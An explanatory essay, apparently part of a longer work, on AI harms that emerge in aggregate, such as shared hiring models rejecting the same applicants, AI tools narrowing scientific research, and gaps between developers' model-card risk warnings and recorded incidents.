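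Stopping early keeps the cars from blocking anyone, and it is a clear improvement on the 55 minutes Waymo took in December. But it leaves passengers without a ride, which will matter more as more people depend on robotaxis. It also requires a forecast, and an earthquake could cut the power and the phone network together without warning, while hundreds of cars are on the road. Koopman said after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle a blackout, but the DMV's summary of its new rules doesn't mention such a test.

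## Aggregation: many employers using the same screening model

When many employers screen job applicants with the same software, the harm appears only in their combined decisions, which no single employer sees. This makes it harder to notice than the blocked streets in San Francisco, which everyone there could see.

Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five warehouses, and each warehouse rejects 70% of them. If the warehouses judge people independently, all five will reject about 170 applicants (0.7⁵, or about 17%). If they all use one model with the same cut-off, all five will reject the same 700.

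| | Independent screening | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| People each warehouse rejects | 700 | 700 |
| People all five reject | 168 | 700 |
| People at least one warehouse considers | 832 | 300 |

Each warehouse rejects 700 people either way. An auditor who examined one warehouse's rejection rate, accuracy and treatment of each racial group could get identical results in both cases.

Job applicants rarely know what software was behind their rejections. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Employer after employer turned Behm down, and he eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

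### How better software can lead to worse hires

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop. The usual worry is that one flaw will affect everyone at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that employers can also be worse off in normal conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters.

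In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can observe. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with the algorithm. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

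Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A recruiter puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows a firm's average gain under one of the paper's ranking models. In that model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 2 times less likely for recruiters and 2.2 times less likely for the algorithm.

| | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
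|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both firms choose it, each gets 6.19, less than the 6.21 each would have gotten if both had kept their recruiters.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. If both firms use it, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own recruiter, the second firm would get that recruiter's first choice unless the other firm had already hired the same person. When two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is worth more on average than the second choice. So at equal accuracy, the second firm does better with a recruiter.

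Suppose the algorithm becomes just accurate enough to make up for this, so that a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. With a recruiter, that firm does worse than it would if its competitor also used a recruiter, because a more accurate competitor takes the best candidate more often. Two firms that share the algorithm are therefore both worse off than if they both used recruiters. A slight further improvement gives each firm a definite reason to choose the algorithm, but still leaves both worse off than they would be with recruiters.

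The proof assumes that a first choice is better than a runner-up when rankings disagree, and that a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates available. Both assumptions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not all. In one model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in an example with 15 candidates it helps the second firm. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, hiring improves overall.

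The loss to employers is also small in most of the worked examples, so applicants may have more to worry about than employers do. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and point out that a small, steady loss might be hard to notice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

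### People whom every system fails

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named the applicants' side of the problem "outcome homogenisation". They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. The result is 1 for the warehouses with independent screening and 0.70/0.168, or about 4.2, for those with a shared model.

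They then trained sets of models on German credit records and American census data, some sets on the same records and others on separate samples. Both kinds made almost the same number of mistakes, but the models that shared data were generally wrong about the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results. In the image tests, the models trained from scratch were the most likely to be wrong about the same people. A common supplier therefore does not always make outcomes more uniform.

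In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial systems for each of three tasks (judging the mood of a text, reading emotions in faces and recognising spoken commands). The systems came from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In all 11 data sets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. In one set of 2,000 recordings, the systems individually failed on 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with about 2.7% expected from independent mistakes.

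Updates did little to fix the items that all three systems got wrong. When one system improved, only about 10% of its corrections were on these items, though they made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. One Amazon update fixed 78 of these shared failures and created 78 new ones.

Some shared failures may occur because the items are hard. The systems failed together more often on faces whose expression people disagreed about, but also on some faces that nearly everyone read the same way.

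### Evidence from three million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reported the first measurement from real hiring. It used records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk. The records cover about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A model scores how each applicant played and either recommends them or does not. Recruiters rarely look at the applications it does not recommend, which make up an average of 41.8% of applications per position.

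About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had a 41.8% rejection rate and rejections were independent, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This rough calculation treats all positions alike, but the researchers allowed for the differences and still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

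This can happen even when employers set different criteria, as pymetrics let them do. It trained models to recognise people who played its games like at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role. Some employers shared a model, but few applicants were screened by the same one twice. Most of the overlap came from different models that used the same information, because 12 of the games were the same for everyone and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

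For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who heard back from no company was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economists had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Recruiters who shared no tool would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so some of the overlap at pymetrics may reflect differences in ability rather than the shared model.

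The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people do not apply for every position. When the simulation limited applicants to positions that were connected to their real choices through other applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

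### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether this would help, using answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

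Twenty language models then rated 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In a simulated market of 20 firms, each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms' interview decisions had been independent.

Some of those résumés were probably a bad fit for the job, and all the firms in each simulation used the same job description, which makes agreement more likely. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. If the link between accuracy and agreement has held since then, today's models may agree even more. A firm that switches to a better model from another company may then add less variety than it expects.

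### Do shared models leave more people without jobs?

Raghavan helped prove the 2021 result, but he and Hedden think critics have overstated the danger. Suppose the five warehouses have 150 jobs between them. Then 850 of the 1,000 applicants go without a job whether or not the warehouses share a model. If more people pass the screening, more are rejected at the next stage. The arithmetic at the start of this section therefore counts people whom no employer considers, not people left unemployed.

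Even if a shared screening model doesn't change the number of jobs, it matters who goes without them. Suppose a model gives a low score to Marek, a good forklift driver, because he took two years off to care for his father. Every warehouse that uses the model repeats the mistake. Independent recruiters would make mistakes too, but their mistakes would be spread over more people, and Marek would probably get an interview somewhere. A long run of rejections can exhaust a person's savings and damage his health, so concentrating the mistakes on a few people may do more harm than spreading them out.

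Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would change its ranking as people gained experience or qualifications. At pymetrics, though, an applicant's stored results stayed the same for most of a year, whatever she learned in that time. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms uses more information and so tends to find better candidates. One algorithm that combined all the others could do as well, but they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

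Some applicants may gain from a shared model. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, showed that in their theoretical model, everyone hired under monoculture gets a job at the employer they like best. The strongest candidates receive offers from every employer and can choose, whereas with independent rankings a candidate's only offer may come from her eighth choice. Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency in their simulations, and also found that a shared model reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Submitting 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when all the firms used one model, and about seven times as likely when the firms chose independently. The gain in choice depends on people wanting different employers, and it goes only to those who get hired.

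Human judgements are also less independent than assumed in the arithmetic, because recruiters often share prejudices and companies with similar needs look for similar people. Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists checking 656 skin photographs for cancer failed on the same patients even more consistently than two AI models did. But the models' shared failures were most pronounced on dark skin, a pattern the doctors did not show. In hiring, an earlier study found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so a person who meets bias at one company may well escape it at the next. A shared model removes that chance, although Hedden and Raghavan point out that it also lets auditors look for and correct bias in one place.

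### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may show how much of this can be established in court. Workday sells software that more than 11,500 organisations use to manage staff and hiring. Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools learned from biased data or copied employers' past discrimination, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

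No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 a judge let people aged 40 and over join the case as a group, but Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. The judge held that this did not prevent a group case at such an early stage (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

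More than 15,000 people have since joined. The plaintiffs now also want to represent applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the existing age-discrimination group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each employer turns on and configures the tools itself, and that there is no evidence the tools ever scored most of the 15,000. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

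Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the software may have made little difference. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a better comparison would be how often similar applicants got interviews at the two groups of employers.

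### Who could measure the harm

Measuring the harm requires following the same people from one employer to the next. For each application, a researcher would need an identifier for the person, the employer, the version of the model, its score and cut-off, whether a human read the application, and whether an offer followed. She could then compare the share of people whom every employer rejected with the share expected if employers decided independently. To separate the model's effect from applicants' weaknesses, she would also need data from similar employers that did not use the model, or earlier records from the employers that did, dating from before they adopted it.

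A vendor has many of these records for its own clients. Because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier, it could have made the basic comparison at any time, without predicting who would be harmed. A vendor whose models really differed would have passed this check. But when employers use different vendors whose models happen to agree, no single company has all the records needed for the comparison. Toups and colleagues add that nobody is responsible for such failures, so no company has much reason to act alone.

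That leaves governments and courts. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers, which can hide gaps between groups at a single employer. At pymetrics, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall. The ratio of those rates, 0.90, is well above 0.8, the level below which American regulators may investigate. Yet in 10.6% of positions the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of those positions. An audit therefore needs to examine each position separately and also follow applicants across employers.

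The city could add both requirements to its audits. The European Union could include them in the AI Act's risk assessments for such software. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, could look for the same patterns when it investigates.

Lawsuits are a less dependable way to get the data. In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday also says the data it handed over contains no ages, although the largest group of plaintiffs is suing over age. The pymetrics researchers got much better records because pymetrics chose to share them, and the researchers' access ended in December 2025.

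## Aggregation: AI tools and the range of scientific research

Unlike job applicants rejected by a shared screening model, a scientist whose AI tool helps her publish more papers has no reason to complain, even if similar tools are drawing her colleagues to the same few topics.

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025. Their study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

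### Finding the papers that used AI

The researchers could not read all 41 million papers, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, with a random 1% of the remaining papers as examples of non-AI work. They then used the model to find more publications that consist mostly of AI papers, and trained it again on those.

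Twelve experts checked the results on 220 papers from each discipline, with three experts labelling each paper. The experts nearly always agreed with each other, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged, and has a maximum of 1.

The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. It could detect only AI use that shows in a title or abstract. A chemist who trained a neural network to predict how molecules behave would probably mention it there, but one who only asked ChatGPT for a research idea probably wouldn't, so the model would count her paper as not using AI.

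Most of the AI in the study is also older than today's language models. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images. Only about 12% of the papers date from 2023 or later. The main results looked similar for these papers, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the period was too short for them to follow careers.

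### What individual scientists gained

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

These gaps exaggerate how much AI helped, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. The study adds to this problem by counting anyone who has published at least one AI paper as an AI user. Suppose AI had no effect and every paper had a 0.75% chance of using it. Someone with 5 papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 100 papers would have about a 53% chance. The AI users would then look far more productive than everyone else.

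A longer version with the same title (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a fairer comparison. The researchers matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts up to that point. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24.45% more citations a year. When the researchers matched scientists on early output instead, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year by the tenth year.

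So most of the threefold gap in output probably reflects who chose to use AI. Even 9.61% may be too high. Matching on three early years cannot account for ambition or a well-funded laboratory, and people who went on to publish a lot were less likely to remain in the group that never used AI. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, but some benefit to the individual still seems likely.

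### How the range of topics narrowed

To measure breadth, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point with 768 coordinates. Papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

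where pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of the group. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Because the measure depends on the farthest paper, one unusual paper can change it a lot. For example, papers at 0, 2, 4 and 10 on a line have their centre at 4 and an extent of 6. If the last paper moves from 10 to 6, the centre moves to 3 and the extent drops to 3. But AI papers also had lower entropy, a measure of how evenly papers spread across topics, so a few outliers probably do not explain the result. Shared vocabulary may explain part of the result, since abstracts that all mention neural networks could look alike even when their subjects differ.

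The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63% goes further than the evidence. The researchers compared equal numbers of AI papers and other papers, not science with and without AI. If scientists wrote their AI papers in addition to everything else, science as a whole would cover as many topics as before. The range of topics narrows only to the extent that scientists give up other topics to write AI papers.

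The availability of data best explains the clustering. A geologist can train a model on millions of satellite images, but not on the few rocks that survive from the Earth's earliest years. AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's funding and earlier citations made almost no difference.

Hao and colleagues also found 22% less "follow-on engagement" around AI papers. This measures how often papers that cite the same original also cite each other. If 10 papers cite an original, they form 45 pairs, and if 9 of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%. A 22% drop would leave about 7 linked pairs. They describe "lonely crowds" around popular topics, in which groups may duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

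A more innocent reason may be that the papers citing an AI paper covered a range of subjects 3.46% wider than those citing other papers. A cardiologist and a botanist who use the same method for analysing images have little reason to cite each other.

It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range does. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between breadth and either citations or a measure of novelty. They take this to mean that variety does not harm a field, but the result also gives no sign that narrow fields do worse. They acknowledge that concentrating on a few problems can speed up replication and practical solutions. A narrower range might still prevent some discoveries, which citation counts would not show.

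### An experiment with short stories

An experiment can rule out selection by randomly assigning who gets to use AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated about six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

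| Compared with writers who had no AI | One idea offered | Up to five ideas offered |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Usefulness here means that a story suits its readers and that a publisher might develop it into a book. The similarity scale runs from 0 to 100, but stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so an increase of 0.87 is about 11% of that range. The effect is modest, though random assignment makes it fairly clear that access to the ideas caused it.

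The writers who gained most had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test, which asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. When offered five ideas, they wrote stories that scored about as well as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

Readers found the stories more novel even though the stories had become more alike, because each reader saw only about six of the 293, two on each topic, and judged them against what they expected a story to be like. Only someone who compared the whole set could see the similarity. The writers did not notice the improvement, since those with access to AI rated their own work no higher than the others did.

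The stories became more alike because the writers drew on similar ideas. Every request on the same topic sent GPT-4 the same sentence, and the stories in the AI groups were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the stories people wrote without AI.

Offering five ideas instead of one restored little of the variety, and chance could easily explain the difference between 0.87 and 0.72. Writers could not change the request, so the experiment doesn't show whether better prompting would help. A writer who described her own half-finished plot might well get a less generic idea. Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. In 2025 tests by Kim and colleagues, models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer, though picking a test answer is rather different from inventing a plot.

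The older tools in the Nature study mostly analysed data and did not suggest ideas, so the experiment does not explain the pattern found there. Scientists who now ask a language model what to study next may face both effects, because they would draw on similar suggestions and also favour topics with plenty of data.

### More papers for the same reviewers

Small individual gains can also add up to a heavy load on the people who check the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In November 2026, its list for 2027 had 1,665. One author who submits an extra paper does no noticeable damage. If each paper needed three reviews and the 99 members of the programme committee wrote them all, each member would write about 24 reviews for 800 papers and about 50 for 1,665. In practice, outside reviewers share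 the work.

The organisers had expected this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. The committee was concerned that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, leaving them unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

The new rules allow each author at most five submissions. Papers must carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC requires authors to disclose any substantial use. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn. The number of papers under review may therefore be below 1,665.

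The videos should deter people who can't explain their papers, but reviewers don't have to watch them, and watching 1,665 of them would take about 700 hours. The limit of five papers doesn't stop a thousand people from each submitting one extra paper. The blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) also warns that the limit could hurt students with a very active adviser, and that the videos could hurt non-native English speakers.

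AI may not be the only cause of the rise. Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Will We Judge?* that young researchers were already publishing more papers before AI, often with the smallest result a conference would accept, because departments count papers when they hire. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) describes hiring freezes at many universities, which may also push candidates to submit more. The 2027 conference is part of a larger joint meeting, which may attract extra authors.

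But these pressures would not normally double submissions in a single year, and other conferences grew at the same time, so AI is very probably the main cause. Submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Gault (2026) reported that submissions to arXiv, where scientists post papers before review, had doubled in two years, and that arXiv was limiting how many it accepted because its moderators could not keep up.

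Economics is a partial exception. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that between 25% and 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by summer 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but the submission figures he obtained from conferences and journals rose less. Widespread use of AI therefore does not always overwhelm reviewers, or at least not everywhere at once.

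A group of theory professors has proposed reducing the incentive to write so many papers. Fortnow reports that they advise hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

### Why satisfied users hide the loss

Suppose Leila, a biologist, asks an AI tool what to study next. It suggests a protein with plenty of public data, she publishes a paper on it within months, and she gives the tool a high rating. Forty other laboratories get much the same suggestion and are just as pleased. Another protein, which has little data but might have led to a new drug, goes unstudied, and nobody complains because they don't know what they missed.

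The tool's developer can see that many users ask about the same protein, but many scientists have always worked on popular subjects. To recognise a loss, the developer would need to know what these scientists would have studied without the tool. For comparison, Hao and colleagues had a database that includes papers by people who did not use AI, and Doshi and Hauser had a group of writers without access to it. A developer's own records cover only its users, and usually only their conversations, not the papers they later publish. Conference organisers can count the papers but can't tell which tools the authors used unless they say so.

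Better disclosure would help with this. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urges journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. Researchers could then compare papers without guessing at AI use from abstracts. Fortnow expects that once departments use such statements to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

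Before release, a developer could still ask several hundred scientists for a research idea in their field, ask its model the same question several hundred times, and compare how similar the ideas are within each set. A model with varied suggestions would pass this simple check, which doesn't require anyone to predict which topics might suffer. To find out whether the tool changes what people work on, the developer could withhold its suggestions from a random group of volunteers for a year or two and compare what they publish with what the other volunteers publish.

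Acting on a bad result would be harder, because variety can be worse for the individual user. The neglected protein may be a worse choice for Leila, who needs a paper before her contract ends, even if her field would benefit from somebody studying it. A tool that recommended it to her might well get a lower rating.

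## What developers expect compared with the harms recorded

The cases so far each concern one company or one kind of product, so they cannot show what AI developers in general expect to go wrong. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to find out in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. They then compared the risks in those cards with MIT's risk repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

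### Half a million model cards

In July 2024 Hugging Face had 461,181 model cards, and 64,116 of them, or 14%, had a section on risks or limitations. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had not filled in the details the template asked for. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risk. Many developers had copied the text from somebody else's card, so there were just 2,672 distinct risk sections.

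They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out every risk in the cards (37,401, including copies) and to sort those risks and the incidents into seven categories. MIT's human coders had already sorted the repository into the same categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
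| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults in a model's own output. The first two categories make up 81% of the risks they described but 51% of incidents. Malicious use makes up 4% of the risks and 22% of incidents. Most of those incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

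Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use. The evidence about researchers is weak, because a gap between 17% and 22% could come from how the items were sorted. As a check, GPT-4o also sorted the repository. It classified 32 risks as malicious use, about 3% of the repository, that the human coders had put elsewhere. If it did the same with the incidents and rarely made the opposite mistake, most of the gap would disappear.

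The gap for developers is too large for that explanation, but it may partly reflect which models people share on Hugging Face. Someone who publishes a program that sorts film reviews has little reason to warn about fraud. The incidents, by contrast, often involve large commercial products, and some involve cars or robots. The study compares totals and doesn't trace any incident to the model's card, so it cannot show that the developers of the misused models failed to warn about misuse.

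Copying also distorts the developers' column. If the developer of a popular model warns of biased output and 3,000 people publish adapted versions with the same model card, bias gains 3,000 mentions from one developer's judgement. The study also leaves out everything written since July 2024 and documents that companies publish elsewhere, such as the system cards on OpenAI's website.

The shares don't measure how likely anyone thought a harm was, either. Researchers usually list each risk once in a framework, whether they expect it to happen every day or hardly ever, so the 18% for socioeconomic and environmental harm doesn't mean that they expect it to make up 18% of all harm.

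Even a developer who names the right category of harm may have foreseen very little. The card for one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". That description fits the scam in Canada, but it also fits many harmless videos, so a tester wouldn't know what to look for. The only risk stated on some other cards was that the model "makes mistakes". Rao and colleagues recommend that a stated risk at least specify the situation in which the harm might occur.

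### Is ordinary malfunction the bigger problem?

A critic could instead conclude from these figures that developers are right to worry mainly about models that don't work properly, and that people who study the side effects of working systems are neglecting a simpler problem. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a strong case for this. It argues that many AI products on the market do not work, and that scholars and policymakers overlook this because they take the sellers' claims for granted.

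Raji and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, an algorithm that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people in Michigan for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. They also cite New York's transport authority, which reportedly found a 100% error rate in a trial of face recognition and went ahead with the programme anyway. They point out that deciding what to do about a product is much easier when it doesn't work, because it should not be on sale and nobody has to weigh its benefits against its harms.

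Some counts of incidents support them, including Hoffmann's random sample of 200 and the count in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025).

| Who counted | Incidents | Labels per incident | Malfunction | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 | One or more | 44.5% | At least 24% |
| Gao and colleagues | 874 | One or more | 50.3% | 27.7% |
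| Rao and colleagues | 869 | One | 24% | 22% |

All three used the AI Incident Database, and the last two took nearly the same set of incidents from it in the same month. Yet malfunction accounts for half of the incidents in one count and a quarter in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from how many labels a coder could give each incident. If face recognition software leads to the arrest of an innocent Black man, a coder who can use several labels may record both unreliability and bias, while one who has to choose a single label may record only bias. The categories also differ, since Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure. Her figure of 89 cases out of 200 also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction.

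Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a database of more than 800 because the technology in them had failed, so their set can't be used to estimate what share of harms involve such failures.

Raji and colleagues also define failure broadly. Their list of products that don't work includes a hospital algorithm that favoured healthy patients over sick ones, apparently the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. That algorithm predicted costs accurately but failed to find the sickest patients, so whether it malfunctioned depends on which task one thinks it had. A developer who tested its cost predictions would have seen no malfunction. In 2022, Raji and colleagues also thought that much of the concern about misuse of generative models rested on hype, but Grok's users have since done a lot of harm with a system that works.

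More fundamentally, incident databases record little of the harm that builds up slowly or affects many people slightly. Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalists, so it contains too many attention-grabbing events and probably too few side effects of working systems. Records that journalists didn't have revealed the police delays in Chicago and the applicants whom every employer rejected.

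A count of incidents also doesn't measure their size. Google's image search once showed a Barbie doll as the first female result for "CEO", which counts as one incident in the database. All 20,000 false accusations in Michigan could also be counted as one incident.

Malfunctions are common, and developers should keep testing for them. But the model cards and incident counts cannot show which of the five routes does the most harm. A developer who divided her testing budget according to the table above would spend almost nothing on interaction and aggregation, whose harms are rarely recorded mainly because few people have been in a position to report them.

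### Why developers notice some harms and miss others

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton listed five reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. They may not know enough. They may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the intended result so much that they ignore other results. They may feel that their values require an action whatever its consequences. Lastly, a prediction may change what people do and so turn out to be false.

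Several of Merton's reasons fit the cases above. Waymo relied on a system of help requests that had worked in smaller blackouts, a mistake of the kind he described. The engineers who disabled the emergency brake on Uber's car were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, which is close to his third reason.

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, on a problem of timing: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

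Software developers can sometimes avoid this dilemma. OpenAI restored its previous model in about a day, and the maker of the hospital algorithm found a much better target years after release. A system is harder to change once other people have organised their work around it, as thousands of employers have done with Workday's software. Developers therefore have good reason to look for harm during a small first release, when there is something to observe and few people depend on the product.

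In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking for a statement on each paper's wider effects, including possible misuse and the consequences of failure. Boyarskaya and two colleagues also read 35 of the accepted papers to see how researchers wrote about harm. Some researchers used the statement to promote their work. Others attributed bad intentions only to users, or assumed that theoretical work was exempt. One group wrote that its work was academic and did "not pose foreseeable risks" in defence, security and other sensitive fields.

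The three borrow the term "failures of imagination" from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. They noticed that authors often forgot people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a lecturer whose students rate her online. The women in Grok's pictures and the people waiting for the police in Chicago were in the same position. Some authors did consider such people. One paper, for example, discussed how its method might affect people who earn money by labelling data. But 35 papers is a small sample, and the three didn't check which of the predicted harms later happened.

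The way companies divide up the work makes such failures more likely. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw questions about harm as beyond their power, skills or responsibility. Engineers build large systems from modules, which each person can use without knowing how they work inside. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this splits up the knowledge anyone would need to think about harm.

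Suppose one team publishes a speech recogniser, a second adapts it for call centres, and an insurer uses the result to transcribe claims. The first team knows that its recordings include few elderly speakers, and the insurer knows that many of its claimants are over eighty, but neither knows both facts, and the second team may know neither. All three could work carefully and still produce transcripts that cause elderly people to lose their payouts.

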